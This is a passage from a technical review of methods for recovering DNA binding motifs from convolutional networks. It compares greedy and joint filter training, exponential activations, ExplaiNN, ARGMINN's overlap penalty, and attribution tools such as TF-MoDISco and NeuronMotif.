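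SEISM and CKN-seq also start from different places, because SEISM scores every *k*-mer in the data before it trains a filter and CKN-seq does not. In the eight-letter example, this scoring would find TTGCATCC before gradient descent began. The first greedy filter has no earlier filters to account for, so any success it has comes from the starting point and the model, not the order of training.

Some evidence suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. Wu, Chaivorapol and colleagues (2007) compared fREDUCE with MatrixREDUCE. Both descend from REDUCE, an earlier motif finder that repeatedly picks the word most correlated with experimental measurements and subtracts its contribution. MatrixREDUCE starts from the exact words that REDUCE finds and refines them into tables. fREDUCE searches all short words, allowing more than one letter at a few positions. On 103 yeast proteins with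 a previously predicted motif, fREDUCE found nine motifs that MatrixREDUCE missed, apparently because MatrixREDUCE had started from the wrong word. fREDUCE missed four that MatrixREDUCE found, because they were too long and variable for an exhaustive search.

Villié and colleagues also cite Koo and Eddy as evidence that joint training splits and duplicates motifs. But Koo and Eddy never trained filters one at a time, so their results cannot show whether doing so gives better motifs.

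To isolate the effect of training order, researchers would need to keep the network, the loss and the number of filters the same, and separately vary how the filters start (from random weights or high-scoring *k*-mers) and whether they learn together or one after another. They could then test all four combinations on sequences with planted motifs and count the fragments and duplicates. None of the work on SEISM, STREME or fREDUCE includes such an experiment.

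The association score suggests that good starting *k*-mers should reduce fragments whether filters are trained jointly or one after another, since the whole motif already has the highest score. The training order should matter more for duplicates. If a joint method started its filters at the highest-scoring *k*-mers, many of them would overlap. For example, TGCATCCA contains the last seven letters of the invented motif, appears in about a quarter of the positive sequences, and has a correlation of 0.37 with the label. It could easily outrank the best *k*-mer from a weaker motif. Fitting the residual solves this by recalculating the scores after each motif, so even if most of the first filter's improvement comes from *k*-mer search, later filters may still need sequential training.

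### Where greedy fitting goes wrong

SEISM never revises a filter once it has moved on to the next. Suppose a poor start led it to choose TTGC first in the eight-letter example. The whole motif would then explain a further 48% of the original variation, compared with 15% for ATCC, so SEISM would probably choose the whole motif next, but TTGC would stay on the list. In joint training, the TTGC filter could still grow into the whole motif, because false alarms would keep changing its weights.

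A greedy method can also blend two motifs. Suppose half the positive sequences contain TTGCATCC and the other half contain TTGGTTCC, which differs at two positions. A filter for either motif explains about 33% of the variation. A blended filter that accepts C or G at the fourth position and A or T at the fifth explains 97.7%, even though it also accepts TTGCTTCC and TTGGATCC, which are not real motifs. The greedy method chooses the blended filter, which leaves almost no variation for later filters to explain. Two separate filters would explain slightly more, about 98.3%, but the method would have to discard its first filter to find them.

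The opposite problem arises when the positive sequences always contain two motifs together. Either motif predicts the label by itself, so once the method has chosen one, the other adds almost nothing to the prediction. Lee and Koo found a similar weakness in joint training when a single planted motif was enough for accurate predictions. In both cases, the results can omit a motif that isn't needed for prediction, even if a protein binds to it.

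Fitting the residual doesn't prevent duplicates if a single filter can't represent all of a motif's variants. REDUCE searched only for exact words, but the motif of the yeast protein SFP1 allows two letters at two of its eight positions and so has four exact spellings. Subtracting the contribution of one spelling leaves the others unexplained. For SFP1 and five other proteins with strong signals, Wu and colleagues found that REDUCE could report variants of one motif as separate motifs. SEISM's filters can represent this kind of variation, but the leftover signal in its simulations shows that some of the problem remains.

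STREME deals with duplicates by changing the sequences instead of the labels. It finds the best motif, replaces the main letters of every matching site with a blank symbol, and searches again. This leaves fewer letters for a copy or fragment of the motif to match, though another motif that overlaps those sites may lose letters too. To reduce the risk of a poor starting point, STREME refines the four best starting words of each length and keeps the final motif that best separates the real sequences from the controls. Bailey reports a match with a P-value of 10⁻⁵ or less in 82.5% of the 40 datasets.

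A program needs to find only one good motif per dataset to do well on that benchmark. Bailey also ran a harder test, which mixed sequences bound by 21 different proteins and let each program report 25 motifs. STREME generally recovered more of the 21 reference motifs than the other programs, and only MEME equalled it at the strictest cut-offs. So a sequential method can find many motifs in the same data. Villié and colleagues did not test SEISM this way.

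### Deeper networks

SEISM has been demonstrated only with one layer of filters, which cannot represent many of the ways motifs interact. Villié and colleagues propose, but have not tested, extending it by adding first-layer filters one at a time to a deeper network. Filters already added would stay fixed, while the later layers would learn to combine them with each new one.

Training filters one after another would fail on some interactions between motifs. For example, a sequence might be positive when it contains exactly one of two motifs and negative otherwise. If all four combinations of present and absent are equally common, each motif appears in half the positive sequences and half the negative ones, so neither correlates with the label. A deeper network with both filters could predict the label perfectly, but a method that evaluates filters one at a time would have no basis for choosing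 either.

Training one *layer* at a time would let both filters learn together, but that alone is not enough. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained image networks this way in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2019). They gave each new layer a temporary classifier, trained the two together, and then froze the layer before adding the next. In the simplest version, the classifier only took a weighted sum of the filters' average outputs. This version would also fail on the example above, because no weighted sum of the two motifs' activations predicts the label. A temporary classifier with extra layers could learn the combination.

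On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the simplest version outperformed AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With extra layers in the temporary classifiers, an 11-layer network was as accurate as the same design trained all at once.

This shows that a network can predict well even if training never revises its earlier layers. It doesn't show that the network's filters are easier to read. All the filters in a layer still learn from the same error, so they can split or duplicate a pattern, as in ordinary training.

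### Merging duplicates after training

Some recent work allows features to overlap and groups them afterwards. Dey, for example, clustered the motifs that jointly trained filters had produced.

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) fits simple models, such as decision trees and weighted sums, instead of using convolutional filters. The models use features that a person can read directly, including *k*-mer counts and the spacing between patterns. The software reduces each model to its ten most important features. It then checks whether a feature keeps appearing when the model is trained on different random samples of the data, whether the feature alone is associated with the label, and whether removing it makes predictions worse.

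SeqMaestro was tested on mouse DNA to find which sites are the first to regain a gene-silencing mark after a drug removes it. The models used different versions of the same signal. Some counted the letter pair CG, some compared that count with the number expected by chance, and some counted the distinct six-letter words containing CG. SeqMaestro merged these into one feature, the density of CG pairs, which alone reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the best ten-feature model.

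Merging is important for the check that removes features, because if a model contains two versions of the same signal, removing either one may have little effect, just as blocking one of several duplicate filters may. Saveliev and colleagues did not compare joint with sequential training, so their results do not show whether fitting filters one after another would have found the signal more cleanly.

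## Which changes to the network make each filter hold one motif?

Several designs keep joint training but make filters easier to read by changing the activation function, the form of the weights, the connections between filters, or the loss. Koo and Eddy's large pooling window also makes filters easier to read, but it leaves duplicates in place and discards exact positions before later layers can use them. The other designs differ in whether they prevent fragments, duplicates or both, and each has its own drawbacks.

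### An exponential activation in the first layer

ReLU passes a positive score on unchanged. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, replaced it in the first layer with the exponential function and kept ReLU in the later layers. If $w_j$ is the weight a filter gives to the letter under its column *j*, the filter's output becomes

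$$e^{S}=e^{w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_k}=e^{w_1}\,e^{w_2}\cdots e^{w_k}$$

Each letter now multiplies the output instead of adding to it. The PWM score of 3 became a ratio of 8 to 1 in the same way, by raising 2 to the power of the score, but here the base is *e*.

With an exponential activation, one filter that holds a whole motif separates the full motif from half of it far better than two filters that hold half each. For the invented motif TTGCATCC, a filter with weight 1 on all eight letters outputs e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the full motif and e⁴ ≈ 55 for half of it, a ratio of about 55. If two filters hold half each, their outputs add up to about 109 for the full motif, and about 56 if only one half is present and the other filter scores zero. That ratio is about two, the same as with ReLU. To match the whole-motif filter, the next layer would have to multiply the two filters' outputs, but it can only add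 them.

Koo and Ploenzke attribute the effect to how the activation function handles chance matches in background sequence. With ReLU, a filter can respond weakly to many of these matches, because later layers can learn to subtract them. An exponential activation can make the response to a chance match enormous, and later layers that scale their inputs linearly cannot easily cancel it. Training therefore has to lower the background scores in the first layer, before the activation amplifies them.

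Koo and Ploenzke tested the exponential activation on Koo and Eddy's synthetic task, using 32 first-layer filters and ten training runs for each network. Two of the designs they included normally produce fragments. One has a first pooling window of two positions, and the other is deeper, with four convolutional layers and no pooling until after the second. With most other activation functions, including ReLU, these two networks failed to recover the planted motifs. With the exponential, 93.8% of filters matched a planted motif in the first design and 95.3% in the deeper one.

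They then used ChIP-seq data for the same 12 proteins and doubled the number of filters. In the deeper network, the share of filters that matched a motif of one of those proteins rose from 1.1% with ReLU to 58.4% with the exponential. The share that matched any motif in JASPAR rose from 25.9% to 85.9%. Many of the additional matches were to other proteins, such as CTCF and GATA1. These matches appeared in all ten runs, so they probably reflect real signals in the data rather than the effect of one set of starting weights.

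The new filters were also better at locating motifs. Koo and Ploenzke slid the deeper network's filters along synthetic sequences and checked whether the highest scores fell on the planted sites. With the exponential activation, the average AUROC was 0.889, about the same as for the true PWMs (0.884). With ReLU it was 0.391, worse than chance.

None of these changes reduced accuracy much. Basset, trained once with each activation, reached an AUPR of 0.486 with ReLU and 0.489 with the exponential, while the share of filters matching JASPAR motifs rose from 37.0% to 61.7%.

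### Which property of the exponential matters

Steepness alone does not explain the improvement, because when Koo and Ploenzke gave ReLU a slope of 400, its filters remained as hard to read as before. When they shifted and reshaped ReLU, sigmoid and tanh to resemble an exponential for scores between −4 and 4, all three recovered about as many motifs as the exponential itself. Making the exponential resemble ReLU reduced the matches in both designs that tend to produce fragments, but made little difference in a network with a pooling window of 50, where pooling already favoured whole motifs. Koo and Ploenzke suspect that the combination of a shift away from zero and a sharp bend is important because it lets a filter suppress background and amplify a strong match.

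The exponential needs a suitable scale. In the form $e^{\alpha S}$, it worked reliably for values of *α* between 0.5 and 2. The match rate fell sharply when the random starting weights had a standard deviation above 0.75, but a standard choice for this task is about 0.05. Accuracy declined much less, so someone monitoring only the predictions might not have noticed the problem. Koo and Ploenzke recommend using the exponential in a single layer, because stacking several could produce numbers too large to compute with.

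The network can detect only about as many patterns as it has filters. This drawback is harder to avoid, and large pooling windows have it too. Adding filters solves the problem but leaves more room for duplicates.

The exponential does not discourage those duplicates. In the deeper synthetic network, about 30 of the 32 filters matched a planted motif, but there were at most 24 distinct planted motifs and reverse complements, so at least six filters were duplicates. Later networks, including ExplaiNN and the shallow and deep networks in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, still use the exponential as a simple way to get recognisable motifs.

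### Constraining the weights

*Interpretable Convolution Methods for Learning Genomic Sequence Motifs* proposes constraining filter weights during training so that they remain a valid PWM or an information gain matrix, a related table based on how much information each position carries. Researchers can then read the weights directly as motifs, without collecting high-scoring sequences or choosing a cut-off. They can also start some filters from motifs in a database and let the network learn others from the data.

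This removes the arbitrary scale of the weights but cannot by itself prevent fragments, because a table with TTGC in four columns and equal probabilities in the other four is still a valid PWM.

The method handles duplicates with a separate penalty for redundancy between filters. The penalty is there because, according to the paper, ordinary filters are often shifted versions of the same sequence. The paper calls its results preliminary, so they are weak evidence of how well the penalty works. Koo and Ploenzke add that this approach, like large pooling windows, suits only fairly shallow networks.

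Circular filters are a more direct remedy for shifted and cut-off motifs. The filter described earlier learned ATCC in its first four columns and had no room to the left for TTGC. A circular filter also scans the sequence with rotated versions of its table, so it can learn TTGC in its last four columns. Rotating the table by four columns then produces TTGCATCC. This repairs a fragment caused by a bad position, but two circular filters could still learn the same motif.

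### A separate small network for each filter

*ExplaiNN* changes what happens after the filter. Each of its units is a small network with a single filter 19 letters wide, followed by the exponential activation and max-pooling over seven positions. A fully connected layer of 100 nodes and one final node then turn the pooled scores into a single number. If $g_i(x)$ is the number from unit *i*, the model's output for protein *c* is

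$$f_c(x)=\beta_{c,0}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_{c,i}\,g_i(x)$$

The units learn jointly from the same error, but they exchange no information before their outputs are summed. If one unit detects TTGC and another detects ATCC, no layer can detect whether the two are side by side. This favors learning a whole motif in one filter, as does the exponential activation.

Some evidence for this comes from nuclear receptors, a family of proteins whose binding sites often consist of two similar halves. For 12 of these proteins, ExplaiNN learned motifs that resembled the complete versions in JASPAR, while STREME often reported only one half, even though STREME finds motifs one after another and ExplaiNN trains all its filters together. Sequential search therefore does not guarantee whole motifs, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training order.

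Two units can still learn the same motif, however, because they can share its weight in the sum. *ExplaiNN* varied the number of units in a model that predicted where 50 proteins bind. These proteins had 33 distinct kinds of motif, of which the model recovered 19 with 100 units and only 21 with 300. The output weights and unit scores do help to rank the results. In a separate test, *ExplaiNN* trained a 100-unit model for each of 163 proteins. In 139 of these models, the filter that best predicted binding belonged to one of the ten most important units.

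The price of this design is that it can't represent some combinations of motifs. Tseng and colleagues prove this with four motifs, A to D, and sequences that each contain two of them. A sequence is positive if it contains A and B, or C and D, and negative for any other pair. Suppose each motif that is present adds a fixed amount to the output, and call these amounts $v_A$ to $v_D$. With a threshold *τ* (adjusted for the constant part of the output), the positive sequences require

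$$v_A+v_B\ge\tau,\qquad v_C+v_D\ge\tau$$

so the four amounts must add up to at least 2*τ*. But the negative sequences with A and C, and with B and D, require

$$v_A+v_C<\tau,\qquad v_B+v_D<\tau$$

which makes the same total less than 2*τ*. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

The limitation also shows in real data. On fruit fly sequences that increase gene activity, ExplaiNN's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.61 for developmental genes, compared with 0.68 for a conventional network called DeepSTARR. For genes active in most cells, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.74. DeepSTARR's output depended on the distance between two different motifs, while a second motif changed ExplaiNN's output about as little as a meaningless five-letter control did. ExplaiNN could learn some interactions between two copies of the *same* motif, because one unit detects both.

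### A penalty on overlapping filters

ARGMINN, the network Tseng and colleagues designed, addresses duplicates through the loss. It lets filters work together, but it penalises two filters that respond to the same letters. At each position *i*, the penalty identifies the filter with the highest activation, $m_i$. It then looks for any other filter *b* that responds at a nearby position *j*, close enough for the two windows to overlap. For filters of width *w*, the penalty is

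$$\mathcal{L}_o=\sum_i\;\sum_{b\ne m_i}\;\sum_{|j-i|<w}A_{j,b}\;\big\lVert W_{m_i}^{\,i\cap j}\big\rVert_1\;\big\lVert W_b^{\,i\cap j}\big\rVert_1$$

Here $A_{j,b}$ is the activation of filter *b* at position *j*, and $W^{\,i\cap j}$ contains the columns of a filter that lie over letters in both windows. The double bars denote the sum of the sizes of the weights in those columns. The penalty is therefore zero if filter *b* does not respond or if either filter has no weights over the shared letters.

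With two filters of width 8 and the motif TTGCATCC, the contribution at the motif is:

| Arrangement | Activation of the second filter | First filter's weights over shared letters | Second filter's weights over shared letters | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole motif and empty filter | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Two half-strength copies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| TTGC in columns 1–4 and ATCC in columns 5–8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
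| TTGC in columns 1–4 and ATCC in columns 1–4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The penalty rules out the copies, as intended. It also rules out two halves that read the same window, even though they use different letters within it. But in the last row, the second filter's window starts four letters later and the first filter is empty where the windows overlap, so the penalty is zero. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty allows two filters to split a long motif down the middle.

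ARGMINN also has an L1 penalty on the filter weights, but as before, this penalty is the same for every arrangement. Any preference for the whole motif over two neighbouring halves must therefore come from the prediction.

The penalties are zero for the first ten of 40 training rounds, so the filters learn as they would in an ordinary network. Over the next 20 rounds, the weight on the overlap penalty rises from about 3 to 10,000, and it stays there for the last ten.

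ARGMINN replaces further convolutional layers with attention layers that always read the original filter activations and their positions. A high attention score therefore identifies a place in the sequence and the filters that responded there. Each additional attention layer can take one more motif into account. Unlike ExplaiNN, ARGMINN can learn rules about motif order and spacing. On a simulated version of the REST motif, where both halves had to appear in the right order and orientation, ARGMINN reached 90.9% accuracy and ExplaiNN reached 73.4%.

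### How ARGMINN's filters compare

Tseng and colleagues trained ARGMINN, a standard convolutional network and ExplaiNN on six simulated datasets and compared their filters with the planted motifs. They did the same with five real datasets, using motifs that other research supports. All three networks had the same number and width of first-layer filters, with eight filters for most datasets and 20 for those on DNA accessibility. Adding up their counts gives:

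| | ARGMINN | Standard network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated data** | | | |
| Motifs found, out of 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Repeated matches | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| Filters matching no relevant motif | 0 | 22 | 13 |
| **Real data** | | | |
| Motifs found, out of 18 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Repeated matches | 8 | 27 | 24 |
| Filters matching no relevant motif | 9 | 12 | 12 |

(A motif counts again for each dataset in which it is relevant. Repeated matches are those beyond the first, counted on whichever strand had more.)

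In the simulation with only the SPI1 motif, for example, ARGMINN found it once, the standard network four times and ExplaiNN twice. ARGMINN's filters also matched the true motif more closely than those of the other two networks in 28 of the 29 cases. The exception was the FOX motif in a leukaemia cell line, which ARGMINN missed.

The simulated results are especially clean because ARGMINN had more filters than it needed. The penalty probably stopped the surplus filters from responding to any test sequence, and Tseng and colleagues left out filters that never responded.

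CTCF was the motif ARGMINN handled worst. In the liver-cell data, the standard network had seven CTCF filters, ExplaiNN had six and ARGMINN had three. The filters were too short to hold the whole site. ARGMINN used two or three CTCF filters in every real dataset where the motif was relevant, but only one in simulation, where Tseng and colleagues had first trimmed the uninformative ends from the motif. The counts don't show whether the filters from real data are neighbouring pieces, which the penalty permits, or overlapping copies that it failed to remove.

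The comparison favours ARGMINN in some ways. The standard network's late pooling made fragments more likely, and Tseng and colleagues did not test a standard network with an exponential activation or an early large pooling window. For the real data, they listed the relevant motifs from the matches of all the methods, including ARGMINN, and then looked for support in the literature. The list could therefore include a motif that only ARGMINN found, but not one that every method missed. The counts come from one network per method and dataset, the most accurate of three training runs.

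Adding the penalties to the standard network gives better evidence that they matter. Its first-layer filters then showed clean, relevant motifs without repeats. Tseng and colleagues display the logos but give no counts or accuracy for this test. They added the overlap and L1 penalties together, so the separate effect of each remains unknown. The exact strength of the penalties does not seem to be critical, since accuracy and the quality of the SPI1 motif stayed much the same across 100 ARGMINN models with penalty weights that varied over several orders of magnitude.

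### The cost in accuracy

ARGMINN was the most accurate of the three networks on all six simulated datasets, where motifs were the only useful signal. The largest gap was for the REST motif, with accuracy of 88.3% for ARGMINN, 85.6% for ExplaiNN and 77.1% for the standard network.

On real data the order changed. ARGMINN came last or tied for last on all five datasets, with an average accuracy of 74.8%, compared with 75.3% for the standard network and 75.9% for ExplaiNN. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to useful signals that are not common motifs, such as the share of G and C in a sequence. A network whose filters must each hold a distinct motif has fewer ways to use such signals. The loss in accuracy is small, though, and the filters are much more readable. The constraint may even help when the test data differ from the training data. When Tseng and colleagues varied the share of G and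 C in simulated test sequences from 5% to 95%, ARGMINN's accuracy fell least.

For some questions, a network can have one clean motif in every filter and still lack the most useful description of the data. Saveliev and colleagues compared SeqMaestro's ten-feature models, which can also count letters and measure spacing, with models limited to ten motifs. On a task about exons (segments of genes) regulated by the protein PTBP1, SeqMaestro reached an AUROC of 0.875, while the motif models reached 0.704 to 0.725. SeqMaestro was significantly more accurate than every motif model on five datasets, and no motif model was significantly better than SeqMaestro on any dataset.

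### One window per filter

The designs so far require the researcher to choose the number of filters in advance. In *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures*, Gökmen, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead add filters until another one brings little new information.

Their data come from experiments on bacteria. A laboratory makes thousands of copies of one promoter, each with about 10% of its letters mutated, and measures how active the gene is with each copy. Let $B_i$ be 1 if position *i* carries a mutation and 0 otherwise. The output of filter *ν* is

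$$T_\nu=\sigma\Big(\sum_i W_{\nu i}\,\lambda_{\nu i}\,B_i\Big)$$

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that gives a value near 0 if a binding site is intact and near 1 if mutations have disrupted it. The weights $\lambda_{\nu i}$ can take any values, but the window $W_{\nu i}$ suppresses them outside one stretch of the promoter. Training adjusts the window's centre and width, with a preference for 15 to 25 letters, the usual length of a bacterial binding site.

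Training maximises the mutual information between the filters' outputs and gene activity, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the activity the outputs remove. Gökmen and colleagues illustrate this with a five-letter promoter and five mutants, each mutated at a different position. Only the mutation at position 4 switches the gene off, so the activity of a randomly chosen mutant has 0.722 bits of uncertainty. A filter at position 4 removes all of it, and a filter at any other position removes 0.073 bits. Once position 4 has a filter, an exact copy adds no information, so maximising mutual information doesn't favour keeping duplicates.

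The number of filters affects whether each one holds a single motif. In a simulated promoter with one site for RNA polymerase (the enzyme that transcribes the gene) and one for a repressor, a single filter merged the two sites, while two filters held one each. SEISM's greedy fitting would have kept the merged filter, but here training optimises all the filters together for each number tried. With many more filters, the sites broke up into single letters, the most extreme form of fragmentation. The information levelled off after two filters, and stopping at that point avoids both merging and fragmentation.

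The method also worked on real promoters. In the arabinose operon, a well-studied set of *E. coli* genes, a letter-by-letter analysis showed at least five peaks, but the information levelled off at three filters, and their windows fell on the three known binding sites. For the *tisB* promoter, Gökmen and colleagues analysed 39 growth conditions and stopped adding filters when the next one raised the information by less than 10%. They found up to three sites, depending on the condition. The signal from a known repressor site disappeared when the bacteria were exposed to hydrogen peroxide, as expected for a gene that DNA damage switches on.

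Unlike usual motif detectors, however, each of these filters is tied to fixed positions in one promoter and does not slide along the sequence, so it cannot recognise the same motif elsewhere. This makes the problem much easier than the one Basset or ARGMINN is designed to solve. The number of filters also does not always equal the number of sites. In a simulation where two distant sites worked only as a pair, by bending the DNA into a loop, one filter without a window covered both. A filter with a single window could not cover both sites, but Gökmen and colleagues found that windows help considerably when measurements are noisy.

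### Combining the remedies

No single change removes both faults in a network that slides its filters along long sequences.

| Change | Fragments | Duplicates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large first pooling window | Mostly prevents | Does not prevent | Later layers lose exact positions |
| Exponential activation | Mostly prevents | Does not prevent | About one pattern per filter |
| PWM weights with a redundancy penalty | The PWM form does not prevent them | Discourages, on preliminary evidence | Suits mainly shallow networks |
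| ExplaiNN | Discourages | Does not prevent | No interactions between different motifs |
| ARGMINN's penalties | Allow neighbouring halves | Mostly prevent | Slightly lower accuracy on real data |
| One window per filter, with a stopping rule | Prevents in the promoters tested | Prevents in the promoters tested | Works on one promoter at a time |

The exponential activation and the overlap penalty look complementary, since the exponential favours whole motifs and the penalty removes copies, but none of these studies combines them. ARGMINN's penalty depends on ReLU, which sets weak responses to exactly zero, so filters that do not match incur no penalty. With an exponential activation, the output is never zero, so every filter would incur some penalty at every position unless the network first cut off the weak responses.

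## Can motifs be recovered without reading filters?

A network that stores a motif in pieces can still respond to the whole motif, so researchers can recover motifs from its predictions without reading the filters. Usually, an attribution method first scores how much each letter of a sequence contributed to the prediction. A clustering program then collects the high-scoring stretches from thousands of sequences and averages similar ones into motifs.

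### A score for every letter

The simplest attribution method, in silico mutagenesis, changes one letter at a time and records how much the prediction changes. This takes three new predictions per position, or 1,500 for a sequence of 500 letters. Gradient × input is much cheaper, because backpropagation gives the slope of the prediction *f* with respect to every entry of the one-hot table at once. The score of letter *a* at position *u* is

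$$A_{a,u}=x_{a,u}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{a,u}}$$

Letters that are absent from a position therefore score zero.

The slope depends only on the function the network computes. So in the earlier example of two filters that share the invented motif TTGCATCC, every arrangement gives the same attribution scores, even though the filters' logos differ.

Duplicate filters also cause less trouble. In the earlier example, blocking one of seven copies of a filter lowered the predicted probability of binding by only 2.9 points. Destroying the motif in the sequence silences all seven copies and lowers the probability by the full 93.5 points. But the problem returns if the sequence contains more than one copy of the motif. With two sites that each add 7 to the score, destroying one lowers the probability by less than two points.

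Other methods compare the sequence with a reference. DeepLIFT, for example, can use a shuffled version of the sequence as the reference. It traces the difference between the two predictions back through the layers to individual letters.

All these scores can be noisy. Tseng and colleagues applied three attribution methods to the same five sequences and the same standard network, and the methods sometimes disagreed about whether the true motif had raised or lowered the prediction. They call this network's accuracy near-perfect, but their results list it as 83.8% on that dataset, so errors in the network may account for some of the noise. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) give two broader causes. Training rewards accurate predictions even if the learned function is rough between the training sequences, and gradients include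 changes to the input that no real DNA sequence could undergo.

### How TF-MoDISco turns scores into motifs

A single noisy map is hard to read, but averaging many examples of the same motif cancels much of the noise. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe a widely used program for this:

1. It adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps windows whose totals stand out from noise, which it estimates from shuffled sequences or a fitted curve. It takes the strongest window in a sequence, widens it, discards windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats. The resulting pieces are called seqlets.
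2. If the network makes several predictions, it sorts the seqlets by which predictions they raise or lower.
3. It makes a quick comparison of all the seqlets, then compares each one more carefully with its 500 nearest neighbours, trying different alignments and both strands.
4. It groups the seqlets by community detection, which looks for sets whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.
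5. It aligns the seqlets in each group, averages their scores position by position, and trims the edges where few seqlets overlap. It then clusters the adjusted seqlets once more.

A seqlet covers the letters that mattered at a site, whichever filters detected them. If one filter found TTGC and another found ATCC next to it, the seqlet still contains TTGCATCC.

The program also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate how important a letter would have been if it had appeared. With gradient × input, these are the slopes for the absent letters. In a sequence that contains TGACTCA, for example, they could show that the network would also have responded to G in the fourth position, which the AP-1 motif allows. This helps the program match sites that contain different versions of the same motif.

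For the careful comparison in step 3, Shrikumar and colleagues first tried correlation, but a single large score dominated the result. They replaced it with

$$J(v,v')=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\min(|v_i|,|v'_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|v_i|,|v'_i|)}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the two scores at position *i* have the same sign and −1 if they differ. Their example is the track (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A second track has the same 4 and zeros everywhere else, while a third has the same six negative scores and a zero in place of the 4. Correlation prefers the second track, by 0.98 to 0.87, although it agrees with the first at only one position. *J* gives 4/11 for the second and 7/11 for the third.

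Finally, the program looks for clusters to split or merge. A motif can resemble two others that do not resemble each other, so the program does not merge a group of clusters if any two of them are too different. Shrikumar and colleagues set the thresholds from experience and expected later versions to refine this step.

### Duplicates among the clusters

Clustering can produce duplicates of its own. Tseng and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on the same standard networks whose filters they had compared with those of ARGMINN, their network with a penalty on overlapping filters. In the simulation where SPI1 was the only motif, TF-MoDISco reported SPI1 17 times, along with ten patterns that did not match it. On data about accessible DNA in the human cell line K562, it reported 41 patterns that matched no relevant motif. The totals over all their datasets are:

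| | Standard network, filters | Standard network, TF-MoDISco | ARGMINN, filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated data** | | | |
| Motifs found, out of 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Repeated matches | 7 | 87 | 0 |
| Patterns matching no relevant motif | 22 | 43 | 0 |
| **Real data** | | | |
| Motifs found, out of 18 | 11 | 7 | 17 |
| Repeated matches | 27 | 70 | 8 |
| Patterns matching no relevant motif | 12 | 99 | 9 |

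The counts of repeats exaggerate the difference, because a network with eight filters cannot have 17 matches to SPI1, whereas TF-MoDISco has no such limit. Comparing the best matches is fairer. For all 11 simulated motifs, the best TF-MoDISco pattern was closer to the true motif than the best filter in the same network. For SPI1 in the single-motif simulation, the q-values were about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the pattern and 0.03 for the filter. So the network was responding to something close to the complete motif, even though none of its filters showed it clearly. TF-MoDISco's patterns were also closer than ARGMINN's filters to the true motifs for TAL1 and both versions of JUND.

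Tseng and colleagues then scanned test sequences for binding sites, using the same program with each set of motifs. In all six simulated datasets, scans with TF-MoDISco's motifs found more of the planted sites than scans with ARGMINN's, probably in part because TF-MoDISco supplied more patterns. Neither set was consistently more precise.

TF-MoDISco did worse on real data, especially on accessible DNA. It missed 11 of the 18 relevant motifs, four more than the same networks' filters missed. In all three accessibility datasets, its best CTCF pattern was a weaker match than the best filter.

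This comparison warrants caution because Tseng and colleagues designed the competing method and ran TF-MoDISco with default settings on small networks. They also trimmed TF-MoDISco's patterns to the width of the filters, 10 or 15 letters. Untrimmed patterns are long enough to contain two motifs at a particular spacing. The two halves of the simulated REST motif could lie at any of seven distances from each other, and patterns that differed only in this distance could look like duplicates after trimming. But this can't explain the 17 copies of SPI1, which had no partner motif.

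Researchers can also merge the duplicates afterwards. *SPI1 benchmark reproducibility*, a set of results from Stanford, merges the TF-MoDISco motifs from two outputs of each network and compares them with motifs from MEME, HOMER and a third conventional program. TF-MoDISco recovered many of the motifs these programs found. The motifs it recovered that were not in JASPAR tended to be low-complexity patterns, such as runs of similar letters, so merging does not remove every doubtful result.

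Newer software has changed parts of the procedure. *tfmodisco-lite* is a faster rewrite of the program that also fixes bugs. Tseng and colleagues used this version, so the duplicates they found are not just a fault of the old one. *TF-MINDI* offers four ways to cut out seqlets and compares the seqlets with databases of known motifs. It also links the clusters to DNA-binding domains, the parts of proteins that attach to DNA. This could help identify clusters that belong to the same protein family, though known motifs may be less useful for grouping seqlets that resemble none of them.

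Better benchmarks would show whether these changes reduce redundancy. *inMOTIFin* (2025) provides software that plants motifs and combinations of motifs in real or simulated DNA. Its developers knew of no earlier package that handled the whole process, which may be one reason research groups have tested their methods on different simulations.

### Separating the patterns in one deep neuron

Attribution does not show which part of a network assembles a motif. Logos of deep neurons could show this, but pooling makes a deep neuron respond equally to a motif at several nearby positions, so averaging the sequences that activate it blurs the logo. If TTGCATCC can start at either of two neighbouring positions, only two of the combined logo's nine columns show a single letter.

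*NeuronMotif* (Wei, Hua and colleagues, 2021; final version published 2023) separates these shifted versions before averaging. It first uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters sequences and keeps the best, to collect many sequences that strongly activate the neuron. It then works backwards through the layers. A pooling window of two positions can hide two alternatives, so the method divides the sequences into two groups by their activations just before the pooling step, where the alternatives still differ. Reversing two such steps gives four groups. The sequences within a group line up, and their average, weighted by how strongly each one activates the neuron, gives a clear logo.

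The same approach can separate different patterns, such as a motif and its reverse complement. Unlike a first-layer filter, a deep neuron can respond to two patterns without responding to mixtures of them. Wei and colleagues point out that the consensus of the two patterns may have a negative score for the neuron, so a logo that blends them can show a sequence the neuron does not detect.

Wei and colleagues tested NeuronMotif on Basset and other networks. For one second-layer neuron, it produced four logos that matched the motif of the protein NFIB, each shifted by one letter from the next. For a third-layer neuron, which covers 132 letters, it produced 12 logos with matches to CTCF, CEBPB and a joint motif of DDIT3 and CEBPA. They also used the method on networks with ten convolutional layers, where reading first-layer filters is least informative.

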